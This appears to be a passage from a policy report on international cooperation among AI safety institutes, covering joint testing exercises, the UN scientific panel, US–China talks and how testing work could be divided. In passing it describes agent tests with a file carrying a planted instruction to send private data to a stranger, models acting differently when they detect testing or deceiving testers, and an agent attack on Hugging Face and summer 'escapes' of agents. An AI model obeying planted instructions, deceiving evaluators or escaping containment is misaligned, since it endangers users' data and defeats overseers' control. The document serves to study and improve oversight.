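The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools to prevent real damage. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as help finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. In a few, the agent could easily cause harm by accident, such as by posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

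The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one passed 23%. These rates look worse than the second exercise's, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so the overall pass rates reflect both unsafe behavior and incompetence.

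The Farsi results are among the best evidence so far for involving people who know the language. The smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. Canada's testers read the records and found many more failed tool calls in Farsi, where the model often started on a harmful task and then could not finish it. A tester who saw only the scores would probably have concluded that the model had stronger safeguards in Farsi. Canada's testers instead expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

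Local languages also made the test harder to run consistently. The institutes had to translate about 1,000 tools as well as the tasks, and a tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. Each model attempted each task only once per language. If the 156 tasks are treated as a random sample, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The French and Canadian chapters give different English scores for the same model, 60% and 57.1%.

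Two new judge models disagreed with human reviewers more often than the judge in the second exercise had. The better one disagreed in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both classified one request, for an agent to move money from stolen accounts, as harmless. At the suggestion of Japan's team, the reviewers no longer saw the judges' verdicts while working, which made their assessments more independent.

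Britain's institute led a separate set of hacking tests, which it ran with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The testers gave two open-weight models 119 hacking challenges and usually ten attempts at each. Of the 79 easier challenges, one model solved 49% on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 57%. This inconsistency is a good argument against relying on a single attempt, as the language tests had done. Running ten attempts instead of five added little precision.

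The teams changed one setting at a time to see what affected the scores. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process in an attempt barely helped. Faults in the simulated computers were a bigger concern. They appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The challenges were still solvable, but the scores may understate the models' abilities.

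Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success. The report's detailed analysis identifies this model as Model E, but its summary of key findings names Model F. Model E is almost certainly correct, because two separate analyses in the report support it.

### Why "safety" disappeared from the name

The Network changed its name at the San Diego meeting in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it did so because the members wanted to concentrate on measurement and evaluation so that the science could keep up with AI. Britain became coordinator at the same time and leads the drafting of shared guidance.

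The 2024 pilot gives the official explanation some support. It set out to study testing methods rather than to produce findings about safety, so the new name describes what members were already doing.

But "safety" had also become politically awkward. Britain and the United States had both removed the word from their institutes' names earlier that year. CSIS had already advised the Network in 2024 to move away from "doom and gloom" and talk about safety as a route to trust, adoption and innovation, which it considered a more politically appealing message. The British announcement similarly presents public trust as vital to getting people to use AI.

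The American government has been more open about its aims. NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other governments also pursue their interests in such groups, but this is an odd thing to emphasise in an announcement about shared test methods, and it may make the methods harder to promote outside the Network.

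Both explanations are probably partly right, though the evidence for the political one is circumstantial. A neutral name made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in a group that the Biden administration had helped create. Keeping the United States in the group mattered a good deal to the other members, since most of the companies whose models they want to test are American.

### Turning a principle into a test

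In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and choose settings that suit its purpose. They should check for faults, report each evaluation separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should also state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures. Most of this is standard scientific practice, but the joint exercises had shown that even national institutes could get it wrong.

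The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five questions that members had not agreed on. The UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that individual institutes had written about three of them by the Seoul meeting in mid-2026.

| Open question | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how a model could cause harm? | None of the three papers |
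| What should come first when money and time are short? | France: start with the decision the test will inform, and run quick tests before detailed ones |
| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: as much as possible, except details such as dangerous datasets and ways past safeguards |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None of the three papers |
| How should evaluators test a whole system and not just its model? | Singapore: build realistic settings and combine automated and human scoring |

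The members also completed their first best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is meant for outside evaluators, especially new ones, who use existing tests with automatic scoring. It shows how to put the principle that results should hold beyond the test itself into practice. Suppose an evaluator has 200 chemistry questions and wants to know how well a model can answer them. Following the document's suggested proportions, the evaluator could divide them like this:

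1. Use 4 questions to explore how the model responds, reading each answer by hand.
2. Use 146 questions to try different instructions and settings, and record every change.
3. Test the final version on the remaining 50 questions, and report only that score.

Without this separation, the evaluator might choose instructions that happen to suit the 200 questions and mistake the higher score for greater ability. A separate final set shows whether the improvement carries over to new questions, in cases like the pilot's reading test, where one institute had worked much harder on its instructions.

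Using fewer questions in the final test makes the result less precise. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 questions, compared with less than 6 with all 200. The document presents its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions could set aside a larger share for the final test.

The document also recommends checking a judge model against human assessments of a representative sample. In light of the joint exercises, this should include a sample in every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) provides a useful checklist for this, which covers whether researchers validated the judge in each language and clearly stated where they had not.

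The document does not cover red-teaming, agent testing or uplift studies, though these tests matter most for many severe risks. The members plan to work on agents next. The guidance is voluntary, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which shares some of its ideas, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Shared methods would make it easier for countries to accept one another's results.

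### What two institutes can share

Pairs of institutes were cooperating before the Network first met. The United States and Britain signed an agreement in April 2024, and Britain had also formed partnerships with Canada and France. Australia and Canada have since reached an agreement, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), which the Australian government published in March 2026.

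Australia signed another with Britain in Canberra on 25 May. Besides sharing information and testing methods, the two institutes may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Exchanges could be especially useful because written methods leave out much of what testers know. In the pilot, three teams needed weekly meetings and shared code to work out why their maths scores differed.

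Much of the agreement resembles the Network's own work, but two governments can discuss information they would not share with a larger group. Adan and colleagues suggested sharing some methods for testing national security risks only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence securely, as Britain and Australia do. A British tester could in principle show an Australian colleague exactly how a model broke into a simulated computer network, while the other members received only a general description. Companies may also be more willing to let an institute share results with one trusted partner, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

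The British announcement does not mention unreleased models or classified results, so it is unclear whether this agreement covers them. Britain can share only what companies let it see.

Relying on agreements between pairs of institutes would also leave gaps. The Network's ten members would need 45 of them to connect every institute with every other, and those with the least to offer in return would probably wait longest. Adan and colleagues proposed a secure channel for the whole group, similar to those national financial intelligence units use to exchange information. It could let members send a sensitive finding only to those they trusted with it, without negotiating a new agreement each time.

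## Global bodies and proposals for a world institute

China takes part in several global efforts on AI safety, although it has no seat in the International Network. Two groups of scientists review existing research, a UN forum lets governments discuss it, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. None of these efforts tests models. Some governments want a stronger institution, and researchers have been proposing designs for one since 2023.

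### Two scientific reviews and a UN forum

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second full edition of the review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. It came out in February 2026, again under Bengio, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. It also describes a problem for safety institutes, which is that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

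The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work for all 193 member states. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. It covers benefits, jobs, human rights and culture as well as risks, but not military uses. UN officials support the panel but have no say over its findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

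The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. It mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and adds that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the report hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it also exposes the panel to the same problem of delay, because it will tend to recognise new dangers late.

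Shorter briefs on single subjects partly solve this. The first, on 21 September, assessed the attack on Hugging Face about a month after METR had reported on it. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It found no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* adds that, according to the brief, some agents had chosen to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

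The panel cannot inspect a laboratory, so it presumably relied on what OpenAI and the outside investigators had disclosed. This lack of access is the main difference between assessing research and testing models. If a company plans to release a model next month, the panel can tell governments how often earlier models deceived their testers, but only someone with access to the new model can find out whether it does too. A tester may find a fault in one model without knowing how common it is, so governments need both kinds of evidence. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to test the most capable models themselves.

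Panel members have also tried to calm the debate. On the day the brief came out, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa made much the same point, so Barral wasn't simply repeating her employer's position. But the panel would be wise to keep industry employees from leading its work on their own employers' products.

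The panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where UN member states discuss what to do about AI. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. An annual meeting of this size is a reasonable place to hear from countries that other bodies don't consult, but it is too slow to decide what to do about a particular model.

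### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first talks had taken place as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to discuss incidents. Beijing published nearly the same text the next day but called the talks an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions.

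The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. He said the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job, perhaps at their existing safety institutions.

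The United States has not taken the first of these steps, since federal guidance on incidents is voluntary, and China has no obvious counterpart to the American centre. So even if both governments wanted to cooperate, one might have no information to share or not know which body to contact.

Setting the threshold for a warning is also difficult. Triolo thought that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify under Triolo's threshold but might not under Chan's. However, Triolo's threshold might also produce so many minor reports that officials missed an important one. A sensible compromise would be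 to let technical staff exchange the minor reports and alert political leaders only about the serious ones.

Shortly before Trump met Xi again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as an aim of the talks, so it was probably not yet working. He also wanted the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The UN panel has to leave out military use, so an agreement on it would fill an important gap.

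Trump said the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

### Four models for a global institution

Most proposals for a stronger body resemble one of the four models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Bengio and several people who worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI co-wrote the paper, and the group was fairly cautious about all four models.

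| Model | Problem it would address | Historical analogues | The authors' doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Experts disagree about risks and benefits, which makes joint action harder | The UN's scientific panels on climate change and biodiversity | There is little research to assess, and governments may politicise the work |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | National rules conflict, and countries may undercut one another | The international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy | Standards may fall behind the technology, and states may not join |
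| Frontier AI Collaborative | Many societies cannot build or afford advanced AI suited to their needs | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, and the nuclear fuel bank | Access alone may not help much, and could spread dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Safety research is too small and scattered | CERN and the fusion experiment ITER | Companies may refuse access, and the project may draw researchers away from them |

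The UN panel is close to the first model and has adopted the climate panel's aim of informing policy without prescribing it. But governments review and approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line, while nobody at the UN has to approve the AI panel's findings. That protects the scientists from political pressure, but it also means governments can more easily ignore the findings, because they never had to approve them.

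The governance organisation would have the hardest job, because it might have to check whether countries keep their promises. Ho and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The least intrusive is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could also review national rules and how well countries enforce them. The most intrusive is for inspectors to visit large data centres, as atomic energy inspectors visit nuclear sites.

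A global body could also put countries that stay outside its system at a disadvantage. Countries refuse flights from places that lack certification under the civil aviation system, and they could do the same with AI products from places without adequate rules. But this works best when many buyers take part, and it would do little about a model that people can download from anywhere.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced models and help poorer countries use them. It could also support the governance organisation, because governments might accept strict safety rules in return for access. But a model powerful enough to be an attractive reward may also be powerful enough to misuse. A hospital without reliable electricity or trained staff would gain little from the model. Ho and colleagues accept that other development programmes might do more good with the same money.

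### From a joint safety project to a "CERN for AI"

The AI Safety Project is the closest of the four to a world AI safety institute. It would bring leading researchers together with engineers, computing power and access to companies' models. People often call this kind of proposal a "CERN for AI", but they use the name both for a laboratory that only studies how to make AI safe and for one that also builds its own frontier models.

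Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) took the second idea furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such development everywhere else. This would remove the need to get access from companies, because the consortium would replace them as the developer of the most advanced AI. The plan would also require the United States and China to give up their leading developers, which neither has shown any sign of doing.

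CFG, a European think tank, proposed a less drastic version in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). Its laboratory would develop trustworthy AI for Europe and partner countries, without a ban on anyone else. CFG put the cost at more than €30 billion over three years, mostly for the enormous computing power needed to build frontier models.

A body that only did safety research could cost far less. The British institute's budget is roughly £60 million a year, so twenty countries could fund a similar body for £3 million each. Ho and colleagues wanted the American and British governments, AI companies and charities to lead their project, with other countries joining later. Expecting the American government to help lead it now looks optimistic, because it reportedly asked companies in September to withhold new models even from Britain. If companies paid a large share, governments would have to stop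 them from choosing the research topics.

Under Ho and colleagues' proposal, the project would negotiate access to frontier models with their developers rather than buy it. The developers would worry about researchers copying a model or learning how to build one. Much of the work does not require deep access, however. Researchers can develop tests and attack a model's safeguards through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, but an older model is often enough.

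Openly published models make it easier to study AI independently than it was in 2023. The best ones are now only months behind closed models at hacking, so a world institute could study fairly capable systems from its first day without anyone's permission. But studying open models would not let it find faults in a closed model before release. A modest research institute therefore seems feasible without the companies' cooperation, but a global testing laboratory does not.

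Ho and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by restricting the project's membership, limiting what each researcher can see and reviewing results internally. A researcher might send questions to a model on the company's computers without ever handling the weights. Another team could check the results before publication to remove dangerous details while still letting other scientists examine the work. But these measures favour a small group of trusted countries, while a world institute is supposed to be open to all.

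Staff would also be scarce. Researchers who left a company for the project might make the company less safe, and they would lose daily contact with the systems they were trying to fix. Ho and colleagues propose letting people work for both through joint appointments, which would help with expertise but would not make them more independent of the companies.

### The 2026 call for a new institution

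On 21 September 2026, the day of the UN panel's brief, a group of political leaders asked UN members to explore creating an international institution. Under the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the institution would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. The leaders also asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access.

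The leaders mainly called for a governance organisation, not a research laboratory, although they also wanted every region to have access to scientific expertise. The panel's scientists had argued for action in their brief, suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Their announcement of the brief did not propose a particular institution.

The published list of signatories has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. News reports described the signatories as 22 countries. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*.

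Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, preferred an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its connection with the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, thought the G7 and G20, which are smaller groups of large economies, could be more focused. A UN agency would have wider legitimacy, but the countries that matter most for verification could start sooner in a smaller group.

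### Rivalry, delay and unequal voice

Rivalry between the United States and China is probably the most serious obstacle. According to UN panel figures reported by The National, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. An inspection system that left out both countries would miss most of the relevant machines. But an agreement between just these two governments could cover about 90% of that computing power, so verification does not have to wait for every country to join.

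Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to slow down. McGuire still saw some value in talking, because it could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. An incident channel suits those aims better than a joint laboratory, because it doesn't require either side to reveal how its best models work.

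The history of arms control is only somewhat encouraging. Ho and colleagues note that, after difficult negotiations, countries agreed on a system for checking compliance with the chemical weapons treaty, but they failed to do so for biological weapons. Inspectors might learn secrets that help a rival, and a country may fear that others will cheat anyway. One advantage with AI is that training a frontier model still takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. That advantage will shrink if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

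A new institution would also take time to set up. The UN panel published its first report about ten months after the General Assembly created it, even though it needed no laboratory, classified information or access to models. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of countries deal with urgent risks first, and that a larger organisation work with faster expert bodies. Countries that join later may resent rules they had no part in writing, so the founders would need to leave some rules open to change.

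That resentment would have a basis. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the panel's finding that many developing countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt. A seat at the Global Dialogue lets these countries object, but they need technical staff to check whether a developer's reassurances are true. A world institute could train people from these countries and give them supervised access to models. This might be more useful than equal voting rights if only a few members can understand the test results.

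Broad membership also has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues worried that wider representation on a scientific commission might make agreement harder, because the evidence on AI is limited and governments could try to influence the experts they nominate. The UN panel has members from 37 countries and has so far published quickly, which is encouraging, but it has not yet had to make a finding that it would be against the interests of the United States or China to accept.

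### What rivals can study together

Countries can cooperate on some safety topics without revealing much. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to cause harm. A visiting researcher might, for example, learn how a laboratory protects its models and use that knowledge to steal one.

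They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable topics for joint research. Verification means checking that someone is keeping an agreement, ideally without learning their secrets. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power used in any one training run. Researchers from both could design a device that records how much work a chip has done but not what the work was. Both countries would benefit from the design, and both could try to break it before relying on it. Each would find it much easier to trust than a device the other had built alone.

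A shared protocol could set out how to report an incident, or how to keep an AI agent inside a test environment. After the summer's escapes, Chinese and American laboratories both have good reasons to want better containment, and sharing a procedure for switching off network access reveals little about a model. The two sides would still have to leave out some details, because a full description of one laboratory's defences would help an attacker.

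Tests for dangerous capabilities are riskier to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may show which steps are hardest, and a country could train its own models on the questions. The two governments could instead agree on how to run and report such a test, while each keeps its own questions private. Bessent's proposal to share best practices for testing could work this way, and would not require either government to hand over a model.

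Research on making models reliable is harder to classify. A method that stops an AI agent from ignoring instructions makes the agent safer, but also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon. Rivals might still share such a method if they feared an uncontrolled agent more than a stronger competitor. They could start with already published methods and test them on open models that both sides can download.

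## Which tasks belong at which level

No single level suits all AI safety work, because some of it can be shared more widely than the rest. A procedure for containing an AI agent is safe to share even with a rival, but a detailed test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may not be safe to share with most allies. The European Union's general principle for such choices is subsidiarity, which holds that a task belongs at the lowest level able to do it well. Under its treaties, the Union should generally act only when member states cannot do enough by themselves and the scale or effects of the action make the higher level better. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for sorting AI governance issues. Safety bodies need more specific criteria, because much of their work depends on private models and secret information.

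### Five tests for placing a task

Five questions help to place a task:

- How far does harm spill over borders? A country that suffers only part of the harm has too little reason to prevent all of it, so a large spillover favours a higher level.
- How much would countries save by doing the task once? Large savings favour a higher level, or at least an agreement to share results.
- How much local knowledge does the task need? People who know the language, law or workplace will notice more, which favours a lower level.
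- Who has legal power over the developer? Some tasks are impossible unless somebody can make a company hand over a model or answer questions.
- How much secrecy does the task need? Every extra participant is another possible leak, so secret work favours a small group.

Tasks that need legal power or secrecy are often best done by a particular government, whatever its level. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government can give them orders that neither the Kenyan government nor the United Nations can.

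Splitting the task often helps when the tests conflict. For example, one institute can measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks, and each government can decide what the results mean for its own power grid. The ratings below are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Task | Spillover | Saving from doing it once | Local knowledge | Legal power over the developer | Secrecy | Where it belongs |
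|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | High | High | Low | Rarely needed | Low | National funders, with results open to all |
| General model tests | High | High | Low | Needed before release | High for the most dangerous abilities | A few capable institutes that share results |
| Tests in local languages and settings | Mostly low | Low | High | Rarely needed after release | Low | National or local bodies |
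| Standards | High | High | Some | Needed only to make them binding | Low | Small groups draft, global bodies adopt |
| Incident reporting | Often high | Moderate | Some | Needed | High until someone fixes the fault | A national contact point in each affected country |
| Emergency response | Varies | Low | High | Needed if the company won't act | High at first | The company and the affected country |

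Basic research probably suits several national funders better than a single world laboratory, even though everyone can use the results. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, and the leaders of one laboratory might back the wrong one. Several funders are more likely to back different ideas, and they can avoid repeating finished work if they publish it. The exception is experiments that need enormous computing power, which countries could reasonably pay for together.

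General model tests cover abilities that hardly vary from place to place, such as hacking or chemistry. Spillover and cost favour one global tester, but it could not make a developer hand over an unreleased model. The EU can demand access by law, and smaller countries are looking for other leverage. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in October 2026 that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also hopes hosting AI training will bring it more "access and influence". This leverage would work only on companies that badly want Australian data centres, and they could train elsewhere if the conditions became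 too strict. For now, general tests have to stay with the few institutes that can get access and have the staff to use it.

Local tests can cover an area larger or smaller than a country. Kenya and Tanzania could share a set of Swahili prompts, while India may need separate teams for Tamil and Bengali. A hospital is often the best place to test how a model handles that hospital's records. These tests usually have little spillover, except when they reveal a weak safeguard. If a model gives dangerous answers in Swahili, anyone in the world can get them by translating a request into Swahili. Local testers should therefore report such failures to the institutes that do general tests as well as to their own ministry.

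Companies should report incidents first to a national contact point rather than to a single global register, which is the main alternative. A global register would make patterns easier to spot, but it would also collect details of unfixed security holes, and it would have no power to punish companies that failed to report. It could instead receive a version of each report without the dangerous details. A company should report to the country that suffered the harm as well as to its own government, so that the harmed country doesn't have to rely on a foreign government to pass the news on.

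In an emergency, speed matters more than savings. The company whose model is involved can stop it fastest, and the owner of a damaged system usually has to repair it. National governments can speed up repairs. According to The Tribune, Britain's AI minister said a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The minister also promised procedures for containing incidents that involve AI agents. A global body could help mainly by warning other countries that the same model might reach their systems next.

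### Who should write the standards

A group small enough to write standards quickly may lack legitimacy elsewhere. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups that could write them with the institutes' help. It rates each on how well it could keep up with AI, how widely people would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it would have.

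| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and test methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the main international committee on AI standards | Low | High | Low | Shared terms, and rules that let systems work together |

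The international standards committee belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers, including many countries with no safety institute. But it typically revises a standard only every five years, and developers release several generations of frontier models in that time. Its members are mostly general standards organisations that consult industry in their own countries, so companies could gain too much influence. Fort suggests that safety institutes advise these organisations and nominate experts to the technical working group.

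She sees the three groups as complementary. The Seoul countries could develop a test method and later submit it to the international committee. This order seems best because a small group can find the faults in a method before 39 countries have to agree on it. The International Network has begun this work with its guidance on automated tests. But countries outside the small group will mostly be amending a text that richer countries wrote.

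Fort's example of a standard for the global committee, shared methods for interpretability, is less convincing. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and she notes elsewhere that NIST listed it among the subjects that still need basic scientific work. A slow committee is poorly suited to standardizing methods that researchers are still changing. Incident response plans seem a better example, because NIST listed them as ready for standards and the United States and China will need such a plan if their incident channel is ever to work.

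### Rival ways to divide the testing

The institutes that run general tests could divide them by theme or region, as *AI Safety Institutes* briefly mentions. *Safer together*, a 2024 article by the think tank The Future Society, develops the thematic version, in which some institutes might concentrate on incident response and others on technical evaluations. This would reduce competition for scarce staff. The article also warns that relying heavily on a partner could harm an institute if political tensions ended the cooperation. If only one institute understood biological risks and its government closed it, the others would struggle even to judge a company's claims. Dividing general tests by region makes less sense, because a model's chemistry capabilities are the same in Asia as in Europe.

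Under another scheme, each model has a lead tester, and other countries accept its results (mutual recognition). *Safer together* favours this as a way to save money and spare developers repeated tests. Australia may adopt a version of it. The parliamentary committee's final report suggests that companies training models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the network of safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). That would suit Australia's institute, which has a small budget. But the planned Australian regulator would need to know exactly what the foreign institute had tested, and an institute with a national security mandate may not be free to tell it.

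If every country ran every test, none would depend on a foreign government, and one institute's mistake would not mislead the rest. But few countries could staff this, and developers would face the same requests repeatedly. Institutes with the same blind spots would also gain little from the extra tests.

One central body would avoid duplication altogether, but it would need a treaty to compel access, and if it failed, every country would lose its tester at once.

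Participants in Ziosi and colleagues' workshop on institutes' roles suggested that an institute could coordinate outside evaluators as well as test models itself, and that a network could coordinate this work internationally. This could fit any of these schemes. For example, a country with few specialists in government could hire a private firm to repeat another institute's test. The suggestions are useful options, but a small expert workshop can't show which ones work.

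The most promising arrangement is probably for one institute to lead the testing of each model and a second to repeat the tests that matter most. Institutes could still specialise when they build new tests. Someone would have to keep track of who was testing what, and *Safer together* compares three kinds of secretariat for the Network. A rotating secretariat shares influence but loses experience at every handover. An office inside the UN or the OECD has wider legitimacy but may be slow and find it harder to work with companies. A permanent office in one country is more stable, but the host may dominate. Stability probably matters most for scheduling tests, and the members could limit the host's influence by giving another country the lead on some models.

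### What sharing would save

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the savings in staff time. Suppose that to test a new model, ten countries each need 20 staff-months for general tests and 4 for local tests.

| Arrangement | General tests | Local tests | Total staff-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country works alone | 10 × 20 = 200 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 240 |
| One country runs the general tests for all | 20 | 40 | 60 |
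| One country runs them and another repeats them independently | 2 × 20 = 40 | 40 | 80 |

Sharing the general tests cuts the total work by three-quarters, or by two-thirds with an independent repeat. The repeat takes 20 staff-months, or 2 per country if all ten share the work equally, which is a small effort to guard against a serious mistake.

The table leaves out the work of reading other people's results. If the eight countries that run no general tests each spend 2 staff-months checking the reports, the total rises from 80 to 96 staff-months. That is still 40% of the staff time needed if each country worked alone.

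The work is also divided unevenly. Without any payments between countries, the two that run general tests each use 24 staff-months, as much as they would alone, while the other eight use 4 each. The two testing countries might accept this in return for influence, but they would have no financial reason to. Under an equal split, each country would contribute 8 staff-months, and a country without trained testers could contribute money instead.

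### If the lead tester loses access or goes silent

A single tester saves the most, but the other nine countries then depend completely on one institute. That institute may lose access to a model, as the British institute did with Mythos 5.1. Its government may also silence it, as White House officials reportedly did when they told the American centre to stop publishing assessments.

If the only tester loses access, all ten countries lose their general tests. Another institute could take over, but a team of four would need five months to do 20 staff-months of work. By then the company might have released the model and started on its successor. A second institute that already has access and a trained team could deliver its results on time.

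A second institute helps most if its access does not depend on the same government as the first's. Suppose each institute has a 20% chance of losing access to a given model. If the risks are independent, there is a 4% chance that both lose it. If half of the risk is shared, because one government can cut off both, the chance is 12% (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2²). This limits any scheme for testing American models, because an order from the US government could cut off British and EU testers together.

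A lead tester's silence is in one respect worse than lost access, because its partners may mistake it for good news. The lead tester could announce at the start which model it is testing and when it expects to share the results, and send its partners records as it works. If the records stopped or the date passed without results, the partners would know that something was wrong. The second institute could then publish its own findings, unless its government had silenced it too. The two institutes might also take turns as lead tester so that both stay in practice.

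### Where mutual recognition works, and where it failed

Countries already accept each other's measurements in many fields of science and industry. In 1999 the directors of national measurement institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise one another's standards and calibration certificates. A manufacturer can have an instrument calibrated in one country and use the certificate in another.

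Each country can keep its own laboratory under this arrangement. The laboratories measure the same objects or samples and compare their results, including the stated uncertainties. Experts from other institutes review what each laboratory claims it can measure, and the approved claims go into a public database. Recognition covers only those measurements, so a laboratory that is excellent at measuring mass is not automatically recognized for measuring radiation.

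The International Network's joint exercises are an early version of this. But AI models are much less stable than a metal weight, so a recognised result for a model should apply only to the version, settings and tools tested, and should expire when the developer makes a significant change.

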